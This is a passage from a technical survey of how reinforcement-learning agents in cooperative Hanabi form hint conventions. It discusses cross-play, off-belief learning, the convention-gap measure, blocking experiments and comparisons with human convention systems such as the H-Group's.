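The earlier comparison with hand-coded bots used the low-coefficient agents. With four or five players, a team of agents from different runs scored almost nothing. The higher coefficient removed most of this incompatibility and reduced self-play scores by less than a point.

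Forkel and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised form of training, a large enough coefficient leads every run to the same policy, and that this policy respects all the symmetries of the game. The remedy does not work in Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi for testing coordination. There, the gap closed only when the coefficient was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play effectively.

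These agents probably still used conventions despite their high cross-play scores. Their two-player average of 24.45 is well above the 20.92 scored by the policy that uses only the grounded information in hints, so separate runs had probably arrived at the same protocol. That makes the protocol look less arbitrary by Burge's standard, but the low-coefficient runs found different ones that scored just as well. Whether separate runs arrive at the same protocol therefore depends on the learning program and its settings as well as on the game.

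### How much a change of partner reveals

A drop in score does not show which convention caused it. Yu and colleagues came somewhat closer by measuring how differently the partners behaved. They paired 30 agents in all 900 combinations and calculated how often the new partner would have taken the same action as the agent's training partner. For the three learning methods, this figure's correlation with the cross-play score ranged from 0.87 to 0.91, so pairs tended to do worse when the new partner acted less like the training partner. But this measure gives every action the same weight, whether or not it carries a message.

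Misread signals may not explain all of a drop in score. An unfamiliar partner also leads the game into positions that an agent never met in training, where its network may play badly. When Cui and colleagues trained the levels one after another, the level 5 agent lost all its lives in 0.4% of games with its training partner and in 19.8% with partners from other runs. In over 90% of these losses, the network had assigned a positive value to the fatal play and negative values to the safe alternatives. A misread hint could explain why the play looked good, but it does not easily explain why a harmless hint or discard looked bad. The size of a drop is therefore a poor measure of how much two policies relied on conventions.

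Agents can also score well together despite using different conventions. Hu and colleagues trained two separate populations of four agents each, with every agent playing with all members of its own population. The agents averaged about 23.5 points within a population and 20 across the two. The populations used colour hints very differently, and they did well together only because they seldom gave them. A team that met more situations calling for such hints would have scored lower.

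Another problem is that agents trained from different seeds have nearly everything else in common. Hu and colleagues described cross-play as a "cheap proxy" for coordination with people, and *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) likewise criticizes it as a test of coordination with different kinds of AI agent. The agent in that paper, which receives the state of the game as text and trains by self-play, could cooperate with agents from other learning methods, even ones that could not cooperate with each other. The way an agent receives information may therefore affect which conventions it forms, and comparing runs with the same input format cannot reveal this.

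Wolski and colleagues tested how much the shared code matters. They wrote 22 versions of a program that trained agents to play Yokai using Other-Play with independent PPO. The versions differed in details that separate teams might choose differently, such as the network type, starting weights and learning-rate schedule. Each version trained with eight seeds, which produced 176 policies. They discarded 11 versions that averaged below 5 points in self-play and paired agents from the rest.

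Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different versions averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). For these programs, swapping seeds gave almost the same result as swapping implementations, so the agents' compatibility did not come from shared low-level code.

The result covers one game, one learning algorithm and one coordination method, and the same team wrote every version. It may not hold in Hanabi, where network design did seem to matter in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Their smallest Other-Play networks cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but the larger ones developed different strategies and scored lower in cross-play.

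## Training agents that cannot use conventions, as a comparison

Changing partners after training shows that policies depended on each other, but it doesn't show how much their conventions raised the score. Measuring that requires a comparison with a policy that plays as well as it can without inferring anything from its partner's choices. Ordinary self-play can't produce such a policy, because it exploits any pattern in the partner's hints that raises the score. Off-belief learning, or OBL (Hu et al., 2021), prevents this at its first level by training a policy to interpret every past action as if the partner had chosen it at random.

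### A random past and a sensible future

The method starts from a fixed base policy, π₀, which for the first level picks among the legal actions at random. It then trains a new policy, π₁, to choose each action in three steps:

1. The player takes everything it has seen so far, its history *h*, and works out how likely each possible state *s* of the game would be if every past action had come from π₀. This gives the belief *B*(*s* | *h*) = P(*s* | *h*, π₀).
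2. For each legal action *a*, the player estimates *Q*(*a* | *h*), the average reward still to come if it takes that action and everyone plays π₁ from then on.
3. It chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*a* | *h*)/*T*). The temperature *T* sets how much randomness remains, and as *T* approaches zero the player always takes the best action.

The partner will also treat the player's current action as random on its next turn. The player can therefore rely on the partner to make good use of facts, but not to infer intentions.

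K-level reasoning also begins with a random player, but its first level assumes that the partner will keep acting randomly. Hints are nearly useless to such a partner. Cui and colleagues found that first-level agents averaged about 4 points in two-player Hanabi, whereas OBL's first level averages 20.92.

### The Cat and Dog game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a small game. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob does not. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off, and neither choice affects the score. She can also remove a wall so that Bob sees the pet, which lowers the team's score by 5 points, or bail out and end the game with 1 point. Unless Alice has bailed out, Bob either guesses the pet, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or bails out for 0.5 points.

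Two players with the same light code earn 10 points every time. But strangers who each pick at random whether "on" means cat or dog agree only half the time, so they average ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5 points with any partner who will name the pet he sees.

Under off-belief learning, Bob assumes that Alice set the light at random. Each pet still has a probability of one half, so a guess is worth 0 on average and he does better to bail out. Alice's options then compare as follows:

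| Alice's action | Bob's response | Team's score |
|---|---|---|
| Light on or off | Bails out | 0.5 |
| Bail out | None | 1 |
| Remove the wall | Names the pet | 5 |

The researchers trained ten agents with each of several methods. Agents from ordinary self-play scored 10 points in about half of their pairings and −10 in the rest. First-level OBL agents removed the wall and scored 5 with every partner. Agents trained to respond to a random partner bailed out for 1 point, because removing the wall would average about −4.8 against a Bob who picks among his three options at random.

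Forkel and colleagues tried their own remedy, a strong push towards random behaviour during training, on a version in which the wall costs 3 points and either player can bail out for 1. Their agents learned to remove the wall. When the researchers raised its cost to 8, removing it and naming the pet would still have earned 2 points, but the agents bailed out. Bob's policy stayed so random in training that Alice could not rely on him to name a pet in plain sight. Off-belief learning should avoid this problem at a low temperature, because it makes Bob's beliefs about the past uninformative without making his own play erratic. (Researchers also use the game to test language models, as Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) do in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*.)

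### What the theorems guarantee

Hu and colleagues prove that a given base policy and temperature lead to exactly one new policy. The theorem applies to turn-based games with a limited number of turns, and the temperature must be above zero.

The proof works backwards from the end of the game. On the last turn, the value of each action depends only on the rewards and on the belief, which the base policy fixes. With a temperature above zero, these values determine the probability of each action, even when actions are tied, so only one policy is possible for that turn. That policy then determines the policy for the turn before, and so on back to the start.

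Ordinary self-play has no such fixed starting point, because what Bob should believe about a signal depends on when Alice sends it, and when she should send it depends on what he will believe.

The restriction to taking turns matters because two players who act at once could settle on either of two equally good options, just as they could in self-play. A designer can avoid this by ordering the simultaneous moves and hiding each one until all are complete, but the order may change the resulting policy.

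Another theorem concerns base policies whose choices do not depend on private information. If an action is equally likely whatever cards a player can see, its probability cancels in Bayes' rule, leaving only grounded information. With such a base policy, the new policy becomes an optimal grounded policy as the temperature approaches zero. This is the best a player can do while believing only what the rules guarantee, if everyone continues to play the same way.

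A random Hanabi player does not quite meet this condition, because a hint must point to at least one card. Suppose Alice acts at random, every play and discard is legal, and Bob's hand contains all five colours and all five ranks. Alice then has 20 legal actions and gives each hint one time in 20. If Bob's hand has only two colours and two ranks, she has 14 legal actions and gives each legal hint one time in 14. A hint is therefore some evidence of a less varied hand. The effect was small in simulations by Fukushima and colleagues, where cards played with a random hinter failed 0.10 to 0.53 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints predicted.

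Designers can repeat the procedure, using each level as the base policy for the next. Another theorem guarantees that each new level scores at least as high in self-play as its base policy, apart from a loss that disappears as the temperature approaches zero.

### Training on hands that were never dealt

Hanabi has far too many possible histories for anyone to calculate these policies exactly. One could have π₀ play the early turns and train π₁ from there, but random play hardly ever reaches the positions that a good team has to learn about. Hu and colleagues instead train on imagined versions of positions that the new policy reaches itself. They call these fictitious transitions:

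1. A belief network first watches games played by π₀ and learns to predict a player's own cards from what that player has seen.
2. The new policy then plays real games. On each turn, the program draws an imaginary hand for the acting player from the belief network.
3. The program applies the player's action to this imaginary game and lets the partner reply using the current version of π₁.
4. The rewards from those two moves, plus the estimated value of the player's next turn, become the target for learning. Meanwhile, the real game continues with the real cards.

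Suppose Alice happens to start saying "red" on the first turn only when Bob's card is the red 1. In the real games, Bob could play that card safely every time, and self-play would soon teach him to. Here the program evaluates the play using imaginary hands, in which a red card is a 1 only about three times in ten. Bob therefore never learns to rely on the pattern, and Alice has to find a hint whose literal meaning is enough, such as "1".

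Giving an ordinary learning program the grounded belief as an input would not have the same effect. Hu and colleagues point out that the agents would still develop conventions, and the input would no longer mean what it was supposed to.

The theorems apply only approximately to the Hanabi program, because a network estimates the beliefs and the learning targets assume that the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, while the uniqueness proof requires a random choice.

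### Hanabi without conventions

Hu and colleagues trained four levels, with five separate runs for the two-player game and ten for the three-player game. In three-player cross-play, every player came from a different run.

| Level | Two players, self-play | Two players, cross-play | Three players, self-play | Three players, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 20.52 | 20.41 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 22.71 | 22.50 |
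| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 23.19 | 22.85 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 23.38 | 23.02 |

The first level seems to play much as a grounded policy should. The player knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards it played, a far higher share than for other agents. It knew only the rank of about another 28%, but the researchers inspected these plays and found that the cards were safe whatever their colour. For example, a player might know that a card is either the red 3 or the green 3 when the red and green 2s are already on the stacks.

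This style of play uses up hint tokens quickly, so late in the game first-level players sometimes play a card they know nothing about, but only while more than one life remains.

The same researchers also trained agents by ordinary self-play on the same computing system, using a slightly different learning rule. These agents averaged 24.27 points with two players and 24.32 with three, which is 3.35 and 3.80 points more than the first level of OBL. The difference is a reasonable estimate of what a team gains by drawing inferences from its partners' choices. It is large, given how few points remain above 21, but most of a good score evidently does not require conventions.

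The estimate is uncertain for two reasons. First-level players lack more than arbitrary agreements, since they also cannot make the beginner's inference that a teammate would not have mentioned a useless card. Also, 20.92 is one program's score, and the best possible grounded score may be higher. Forkel and colleagues reimplemented OBL with a different learning algorithm, and their fourth level averaged 24.48 points with three players, compared with 23.38 in the original. In theory the two versions should reach nearly the same policy, so much of the difference probably comes from how well each was trained. If better training would also raise the first level's score, conventions add fewer points than the comparison suggests.

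### How habits become conventions

A second-level player interprets past actions as if a first-level player had taken them. First-level players use no conventions, but they tend to give useful information about useful cards, and to give it in a certain order. When a card needs two hints, they start with either its colour or its rank. According to Hu and colleagues, they choose the hint that makes it more probable, given only the grounded information, that the partner has a playable card.

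Suppose the team has played only the red 1, and Bob holds a red 2. He sees no reds and no 2s in Alice's hand. If she says "red", he knows his card is one of the nine remaining reds, two of which are playable, so it has a 22% chance of being playable. If she says "2", he knows it is one of ten 2s, two of which are playable, so the chance is 20%. A first-level Alice would therefore start with "red" and add "2" on a later turn. If the card were a red 4, she would have less reason to mention it so soon.

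A second-level Bob can use this habit. If, for illustration, a first-level Alice is four times as likely to say "red" about a red 2 as about any other red card, then by Bayes' rule her hint raises the chance that the card is playable from 22% to 53%. In some positions that is high enough to justify risking a life, and playing at once saves the second hint.

Because Bob may now play the card at once, a second-level Alice has more reason to say "red" about a playable card and a new reason not to say it about an unplayable one. If she becomes twenty times as likely to say it about the red 2 as about any other red card, a third-level Bob can put the chance that his card is the red 2 at 85%. A mild habit has become a convention, although nobody specified that "red" should mean "play".

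The trained agents show a similar progression. Fukushima and Puphal found that cards played immediately after a colour hint made up 18.1% of plays at level 1 and 40.4% at level 5, while the share played immediately after a rank hint fell from 36.9% to 24.3%. They describe the change, to a first approximation, as agents gradually adopting a single rule, that a colour hint marks a card as playable. The convention gap, their measure of how far players rely on more than literal information, also rose at every level.

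The results of pairing OBL agents with Color Bot and Rank Bot, neither of which took part in OBL's training, suggest the same thing. Rank Bot points out playable cards by rank instead of color.

| OBL level | With Color Bot | With Rank Bot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.21 | 10.83 |
| 2 | 18.74 | 15.99 |
| 3 | 20.68 | 15.61 |
| 4 | 21.78 | 14.46 |

Second-level agents score higher than first-level agents with both partners. At higher levels, scores keep rising with Color Bot but fall with Rank Bot, as expected if the agents had come to rely on colour hints.

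Second-level players can also learn from what a partner does not do. If the partner passes up an action that looks beneficial, these players infer that the partner probably knows a reason against it. OBL's conventions are therefore interdependent too.

### Why separate runs agree

Each level depends on the one below it, and the first depends only on random play. Exact calculations would therefore produce the same conventions in every run. In practice, the programs come close, although small errors seem to accumulate. With two players, the difference between self-play and cross-play scores grows from 0.07 points at level 1 to 0.34 at level 4.

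Better training can nearly remove this difference. The sixth level of Forkel and colleagues' version averaged 24.35 points in self-play and 24.30 in cross-play. However, both comparisons used different runs of the same program. Wolski and colleagues found that Other-Play agents remained compatible across different versions of the code, but they leave open whether OBL agents would too.

OBL develops a convention only if grounded play already favours it, as Cat and Dog shows. A first-level Alice has no more reason to turn on the light for a cat than for a dog, so a second-level Bob has no habit to interpret. With exact calculations, agents at every level would remove the wall and score 5 points, rather than the 10 that a light code can earn. In practice, higher-level agents began to differ between runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to random errors, which grow from level to level because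 some situations rarely occur in training.

### Is this encoding by another route?

OBL's designers choose the starting policy and the order of reasoning, though they never state what a hint should mean. If those choices determine the conventions, one could argue that the designers have written the conventions in indirectly.

A designer could introduce a convention through the starting policy. If this base policy named colours only when cards were playable, the first level would learn to treat a colour hint as a sign that the cards were playable. A random base policy contains no such rule. A designer also couldn't introduce a convention by choosing among base policies that ignore private information, because they all lead to the same first level.

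The order of reasoning is harder to rule out as the source of the colour convention. K-level reasoning starts from the same random player, but its fifth level, with all levels trained at once, averages 17.21 points with Color Bot and 15.90 with Rank Bot. These agents appear to favour colour hints much less than OBL's do. Agents trained with Other-Play usually settle on rank hints and average 24.14 points in self-play, about the same as OBL's fourth level. The rules of Hanabi therefore do not require a colour convention, and a designer who chooses OBL has in effect chosen one.

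Still, the programmer of a hand-coded bot has to know a convention before writing it down, whereas Hu and colleagues had to study their agents' games to find out which conventions had emerged. The colour rule came from the interaction between the method and the rules of the game, including the number of copies of each card. OBL is therefore good evidence that conventions can develop from literal meanings without anyone stating them.

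The designers contribute more to the agreement between runs. Every run follows the same sequence of levels, which two strangers might not share. But agents can agree without a shared sequence. The self-play agents that Forkel and colleagues trained with a strong push towards randomness agree just as well in two-player games, without a base policy or any levels. Designers also choose the strength of that push, but it does not specify how players should interpret one another.

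OBL also fails to produce some useful conventions. Its agents hardly ever use indirect reference, the family of conventions that includes the finesse. *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (Hu, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) explains that the finesse requires two players to depart from their usual policy together. OBL doesn't explain codes such as BAD's use of red and yellow hints to mean "play your newest card" either, because grounded play gives no particular reason to prefer red and yellow to the other colours. Such a code has to come from chance differences in training.

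## Measuring conventions against the literal meaning of hints

The first level of OBL gives a baseline for play without conventions, but that baseline changes whenever someone trains a better first level. Hanabi also allows an exact baseline, which is the probability that a card will fail if hints have only their literal meaning. The hints and the visible cards determine this probability at any point in a game, so an observer with a record of the game can calculate it for every card played and compare it with what happened. The method works for people, hand-coded bots and trained policies.

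### The convention gap

Fukushima and colleagues call the difference between the forecast and the outcome the convention gap. For *N* played cards,

gap = (1/*N*) Σ *p*ᵢ − (1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the literal probability that card *i* will fail, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if it did fail and 0 if it did not. If a player's cards should have failed 40% of the time on a literal reading but only 20% did, the gap is +20 percentage points.

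In the paper's worked example, hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack at 3, so the card is playable only if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. In the partner's hand and the discard pile, the player can see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3. The remaining possibilities are as follows:

| Possible card | Copies in the deck | Copies in view | Copies unseen | Playable now |
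|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Red 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Red 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Red 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Blue 2 | 2 | 1 (on the stack) | 1 | no |
| Blue 3 | 2 | 2 (one on the stack) | 0 | no |
| Blue 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

Three of the eight unseen copies are playable, so the card has a 5/8 chance of failing.

The player's other cards carry no hints in this example. Usually some do, and the calculation then has to cover the whole hand at once. For instance, if hints prove that another card in the hand is the last unseen red 2, this card cannot be a red 2. Ignoring such links would raise the gap for human pairs from 26.2 to 28.2 percentage points.

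### What can produce a gap

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

- **The shuffle is fair.**
- **The partner's choices convey only their literal content.** One partner who meets this condition picks a card in the player's hand at random and tosses a coin to decide whether to name its colour or its rank. A partner who looks for a playable card to point out does not meet it.
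- **The player acts only on the record of the game.** Chat, a partner's hesitation or an earlier look at the deck would all break this condition.

The proof uses the same cancellation in Bayes' rule as the theorem about grounded policies in off-belief learning. If the partner meets the conditions, its past actions do not make any arrangement of the unseen cards more likely than another, so counting arrangements gives the true chance of failure. The player therefore cannot create a gap alone, however it chooses its cards. In a simulation of about two million plays with such partners, the gap was −0.01 percentage points.

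If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a lasting gap means that the partner's choices conveyed information beyond their literal content. It does not prove that the two share a convention, because a partner who tends to hint playable cards also produces a positive gap. The researchers showed this by pairing the rule-based bot IGGI, which prefers to hint playable cards, with a player that always plays the newest card the latest hint pointed to. The gap was +15.5, even though this player failed on 31% of its plays.

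A gap of zero is ambiguous too. A player who plays only cards that are certain to succeed always has a literal failure probability of zero, so its gap is zero no matter how informative its partner is. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel out. When a first-level OBL agent moved first in games with a fifth-level partner, its overall gap was +0.1, but cards that no hint had pointed to failed 19.5 percentage points more often than predicted, and cards with one hint failed 2.5 points less often.

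### People, bots and OBL agents

Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to two-player games, including 425 that human pairs played on Hanab Live, a public website. Other games came from an experiment by Eger and colleagues (2017), in which 228 participants each played with one or more of three hand-coded agents. Fukushima and colleagues also simulated 4,900 games among seven rule-based bots and 1,000 games for each level of OBL, including a fifth level that Hu and colleagues released but did not report.

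| Who played the cards | Predicted failures (%) | Actual failures (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4 | 5.3 | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1 | 22.7 | +16.4 |
| Rule-based bots with one another | 8.0 | 8.6 | −0.6 |
| OBL level 1 | 7.8 | 6.3 | +1.6 |
| OBL level 2 | 15.4 | 3.0 | +12.4 |
| OBL level 3 | 19.1 | 2.2 | +16.9 |
| OBL level 4 | 22.3 | 2.5 | +19.9 |
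| OBL level 5 | 24.1 | 2.4 | +21.7 |

The bots' result mostly reflects caution. Going by the literal meaning of the hints, 81.7% of their plays were certain to succeed, and four of the seven bots made only such plays. The bots Piers and Van den Bergh provide better evidence because they took a risk on about 30% of their plays. Those risky plays failed about as often as predicted, although their partners often hinted playable cards.

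In the OBL hierarchy, level 5 plays cards that look three times as risky as level 1's, judging by the literal meaning of the hints, but they fail less than half as often. Cards with exactly one hint make up 39% of level 1's plays and 61% of level 5's, but this shift explains little of the extra literal risk, most of which comes from playing riskier cards after a similar number of hints. Among cards with exactly one hint, the failure rate predicted from literal meaning rises from 12.8% at level 1 to 37.3% at level 5, while the actual rate falls from 7.8% to 2.9%. Level 5 often plays a card after one hint when level 1 would wait for a second, as one would expect if a convention were easing the shortage of hints.

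The results for people with AI partners show that the gap depends on both players. Two of the agents, Full and Intentional, select an action for the person and choose a hint to prompt it. The third, Outer, gives informative hints without first selecting an action. People took similar literal risks with all three, between 38% and 41%. The cards they played failed 14.4% of the time with Full, 17.6% with Intentional and 34.4% with Outer, leaving gaps of 24.1, 20.2 and 6.2 percentage points. The gap was also larger with Full and Intentional than with Outer when the researchers compared the same participants across partners.

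To see whether players use the extra information, the researchers compared each card played with the card in the same hand that was safest according to the literal meaning of the hints. In human pairs, the safest-looking cards had a predicted failure rate of 27.1% and would have failed 15.6% of the time. The cards people played had a higher predicted failure rate, 31.4%, but failed only 5.3% of the time. A partner's preference for hinting playable cards could explain why both groups of cards did better than predicted, but the players must also have had some way of picking the better card. With Outer as the partner, the advantage almost disappeared, as the played cards failed 34.4% of the time and the safest-looking ones would have failed 35.8% of the time.

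### One rule behind most of level 5's gap

Fukushima and Puphal broke the gap down by situation. The largest part of level 5's gap comes from cards played immediately after a colour hint has pointed to them. A colour hint gives no rank, so the predicted failure rate for these plays is 41.1%, but only 0.8% fail, a gap of 40.3 percentage points. They make up 40.4% of level 5's plays, so they contribute 0.404 × 40.3, or about 16.3 of the 21.7 percentage points in the total gap. The rule that a colour hint marks a card as playable therefore accounts for about 75% of the total.

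Level 5 keeps following this rule when its partner does not. With a level 1 partner, the cards it played after a colour hint failed 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.8% in self-play. The mixed pair averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that level 1 scores with a copy of itself. An ordinary cross-play test would have recorded only the low score, but here the researchers could also identify a convention that had stopped working.

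Levels 2 to 5 cooperate much better with one another. When level 2 played with level 5, their gaps were +13.4 and +14.0, close to level 2's +12.4 in self-play, and they scored about as well as two level 2 agents. This suggests that each level adds to the conventions of the one below instead of replacing them, so the more advanced partner can still use the conventions they share.

### Where people and agents differ

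When people play a card just after a colour hint to it, their gap is almost the same as level 5's, although they make such plays less often. The two also agree fairly well in other frequent situations. In less common ones, they can differ widely:

| Situation | People: share of plays (%) | People: gap | Level 5: share of plays (%) | Level 5: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after a colour hint to the played card | 29.0 | +40.9 | 40.4 | +40.3 |
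| Just after a rank hint to the played card | 24.5 | +20.1 | 24.3 | +11.9 |
| Just after a colour hint to a different card | 2.64 | +61.3 | 0.28 | +13.7 |
| Just after a rank hint to a different card | 1.33 | +41.1 | 0.19 | +10.3 |

The last two rows are cases of indirect reference. The contrast is greatest for cards that had never received a hint. People played 193 such cards immediately after a colour hint to a different card. On a literal reading, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% (11 cards) did. Level 5's gap for the same kind of play is +6.1.

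A second collection of 1,858 human games, from the AH2AC2 benchmark, shows the same pattern, with a gap of +48.9 after colour hints to a different card. The two collections share no games, but both come from the Hanab Live community, so they are not evidence about Hanabi players in general.

Outside indirect reference, people and agents agree only in some situations. Fukushima and Puphal compared them in 21 situations and called ten of these shared conventions. In those ten, the average difference from people was 15.9 percentage points for level 1 and 4.1 for level 2, with no clear improvement at higher levels. In the other 11, by definition, people had a larger gap than every OBL level, though the difference was usually much smaller than in indirect reference. Across all 21, the average differences were 19.0 for level 1 and 10.2 for level 2.

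People also start using conventions earlier in the game. During the first five turns, their gap is +18.3, compared with +6.8 for level 5. The gaps are close in the middle of the game, at +39.2 and +36.7. Level 5's actual failure rate stays between about 2% and 3% throughout, so its gap rises and falls with the literal risk of the cards it plays.

Level 5 can draw some inferences about cards that no hint has pointed to. When the partner has just played or discarded instead of hinting at another card, unhinted plays have a gap of +24.0 for level 5 and +29.4 for people, a difference within the statistical error. This may be because a player learns from the absence of a warning, as BAD's players do. Level 5 mostly lacks the ability to connect a hint about one card with a different card.

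Despite this weakness, level 5 averages 24.16 points, against 18.52 for the human games in the sample. The human average counts lost games, about a fifth of the total, as zero, but even the other games averaged only 23.3. A larger convention gap therefore does not imply a higher score. The gap depends on how much literal risk a player takes and how often the risky plays succeed, and it does not measure what a team gains by discarding well or avoiding risks.

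### Was the human convention a finesse?

Fukushima and Puphal attribute the human result to the finesse, but another convention could produce the same numbers. The finesse described earlier involves three players, while all these games had two. *Intro to Referential Sieve* describes a system that a player known as timotree invented in 2021, with examples from two-player games on Hanab Live. In that system, a player who wants the partner to play a card names the colour of the card just to its right. An ordinary play hint is therefore usually an indirect reference, and it doesn't require the reasoning behind a finesse. *Turbo v2*, a newer system for two players, keeps most of this structure.

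A few teams using such a system could strongly affect the results. The human sample contains 238 plays made just after a colour hint to a different card. If these teams made ten such plays per game, 24 of the 425 games would account for all of them. The researchers could test this by checking whether the played card was usually next to the hinted one or was the player's newest unhinted card, as in H-Group's finesse.

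How to interpret the human gap depends on which explanation is correct, although its size does not. A rule such as "play the card to the left of the one I name" is an arbitrary code that a program could in principle learn from the score. A finesse also requires the player to work out which card is missing from a sequence.

### Blocking parts of a protocol

A gap measures how far a group of plays departs from the literal forecast. It does not show what the team would lose without those plays, or whether other parts of the protocol depend on them. Fukushima and Puphal tested this by interfering with level 5's play:

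1. They chose a type of play, such as playing a card immediately after a colour hint has pointed to it.
2. Whenever the agent was about to make such a play, the software removed that option, and the agent took the action that its network rated next best.
3. The agents played the same 1,000 decks with and without the block.
4. As a control, the researchers blocked plays at random, at rates that matched how often selected blocks took effect.

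The random blocks are needed because blocking any frequent play disrupts the game. Only the loss beyond what an equally frequent random block causes is evidence that the targeted plays had special value.

The researchers first blocked both players from responding immediately to any colour hint. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, but the agents often played the same cards on a later turn. The share of plays involving cards hinted earlier rose from 34% to 66%. The gap for these plays rose from +6.4 to +17.5, and their failure rate did not change. The hint had kept its meaning, and the drop in score was consistent with the effect of delaying plays.

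When the researchers barred the agents from playing cards they knew only by colour, the loss grew to 5.77 points and the overall gap fell to +3.5. The agents waited for more hints, and the share of plays involving fully identified cards rose from 35.6% to 60.0%.

In a finer analysis, the researchers took the eight types of play that contributed most to the gap, each making up at least 1% of all plays. They blocked these separately and then in combination:

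| Types of play blocked | Points lost when blocked together | Sum of the separate losses |
|---|---|---|
| The largest | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| The largest two | 1.11 | 0.75 |
| The largest four | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| The largest six | 1.71 | 0.74 |
| All eight | 1.84 | 0.77 |

Blocking a single type lowered the score only slightly. The largest type made up 12.6% of plays, but blocking it lowered the score by only 0.39 points, compared with 0.27 for an equally frequent random block. The difference of 0.12 is within the statistical error. None of the eight blocks clearly lowered the score more than random disruption did. Blocking the sixth type seemed to raise the score by 0.10 points, which is why the sum is lower for six types than for four, but that gain did not recur on new decks.

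Blocking all eight types of play together lowered the score by 1.07 points more than the sum of the separate losses (1.08 before rounding, with a 95% interval from 0.72 to 1.47). When only one type was blocked, the agents could use another, but blocking several at once left them fewer ways to act on what they knew. The value of each type therefore depended on which others remained available. This is the most direct test so far of whether the parts of a learned protocol depend on one another.

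### What kind of interrelation?

The experiment shows that some parts of the protocol can replace others. A finesse, by contrast, builds on a simpler convention and works only if the team also uses the plain play hint. Blocking the play hint would also disable the finesse, so blocking both would reduce performance by less than the sum of the separate losses. The results show a combined loss larger than the sum, which suggests that the conventions are substitutes rather than built on one another. The protocol could contain both kinds of dependence, with substitution having the larger effect on the total.

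Some of the blocked types may also be versions of a single rule. The largest two contribute 7.1 and 5.3 percentage points to the gap. Both must be immediate responses to colour hints, because no other category contributes enough in total to include either one. The loss from blocking these two together was 0.36 points greater than the sum of their separate losses. About a third of the extra loss therefore came from the agents losing several opportunities to apply the colour-hint rule.

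The random control is also weaker for the combined blocks because Fukushima and Puphal did not run a random block as frequent as any of them. They instead extended the trend from less frequent blocks. By that estimate, random disruption would account for about 1.03 of the 1.84 points and the special value of the blocked plays for the other 0.81. The random share would be larger if heavy disruption did more damage than the trend predicts.

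The blocks also forced the agents into positions they had little training for. Level 5 averaged about 18.3 points after losing the ability to play cards known only by colour, while level 1, which never learned the colour-hint convention, averages 21.09. The convention is therefore unlikely to be worth the full 5.77 points that level 5 lost. Retraining would let level 5 adjust, so the measured losses are best treated as upper limits.

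Blocking a play also leaves the player's beliefs and the partner's hints unchanged, which is why the plays could reappear a turn later. A more precise test of interdependence would interfere with the signals instead. In BAD's protocol, for example, a player treats its newest card as safe to discard when the partner gives no warning. Researchers could suppress one player's warnings and count how many valuable cards the other discarded. If the players' inferences depended on the warnings, these losses should begin at once, even though both players could still choose any play or discard.

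### Why agents might lack the finesse

Fukushima and Puphal suggest that OBL's design may explain why indirect reference is so rare. Each level builds on the policy of the level below, so if that policy never uses a hint about one card to refer to another, the next level has no such meaning to learn. The gap for indirect reference stays low at all five levels, so adding more levels seems unlikely to help. This fits the earlier explanation that a finesse requires two players to depart from their usual policy together.

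Agents trained by ordinary self-play can learn to use hints as indirect references. In BAD, a red or yellow hint refers to the newest card, and one ACHA agent uses colours to indicate card positions. These codes are simpler than a finesse because each colour always refers to the same position. They show that training on the score can separate a hint's meaning from the card it touches, but not that it can produce the more flexible reasoning of a finesse.

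The two papers did not measure the convention gap for such self-play agents, though the same calculation would work for them. It could show how often the agents' indirect references succeed. It could also help distinguish a fixed code from something closer to a finesse, if combined with tests in which the same colour hint has to refer to different positions.

Any learning method may have trouble with situations that are rare in its training data. Fukushima and Puphal trained a network to imitate the moves in 1,700 human games. With level 5 as its partner, the network reproduced the usual response to a colour hint, with a gap of +59.9 for the newest card. But after a colour hint to a different card, its gap was −5.7, compared with +61.3 for people. A network trained to imitate level 5 on the same amount of data kept most of level 5's pattern. The researchers conclude that what the first network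 failed to reproduce depended on how often a situation appeared in its training data.

The choice of partner weakens that conclusion. Level 5 seldom uses a hint about one card to refer to another, so a person who expected a finesse might also have played the wrong card. Testing the human imitation with a copy of itself would have avoided this problem, but the imitation played so badly that every such game scored zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the imitation failed to learn the convention or tried to use it with a partner who did not know it.

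The comparison is also with people who had learned conventions from others. H-Group, whose members play on Hanab Live, describes a set of conventions that everyone agrees on at the beginning of a game. Even pairs who played only one game together in the sample had a gap of +23.6, which suggests that they already shared a system. The OBL agents had no access to it. Beginners who had to develop conventions during play would be a fairer comparison, and they might use indirect reference no more often than level 5 does.

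## Playing with people and with human convention systems

According to its *About*, the H-Group formed in February 2016. It documented its conventions as the list grew. How well a learned agent plays with people who use such a system depends partly on whether the agent's conventions happen to resemble theirs.

### How the H-Group reads a hint

A hint often points to several cards, so players need to know which one it is mainly about. The H-Group calls this card the focus. In the H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, the focus depends on the chop, a player's oldest unhinted card and normally their next discard. If the hint points to the chop, the chop is the focus. Otherwise, the focus is the newest card the hint points to that had no earlier hint.

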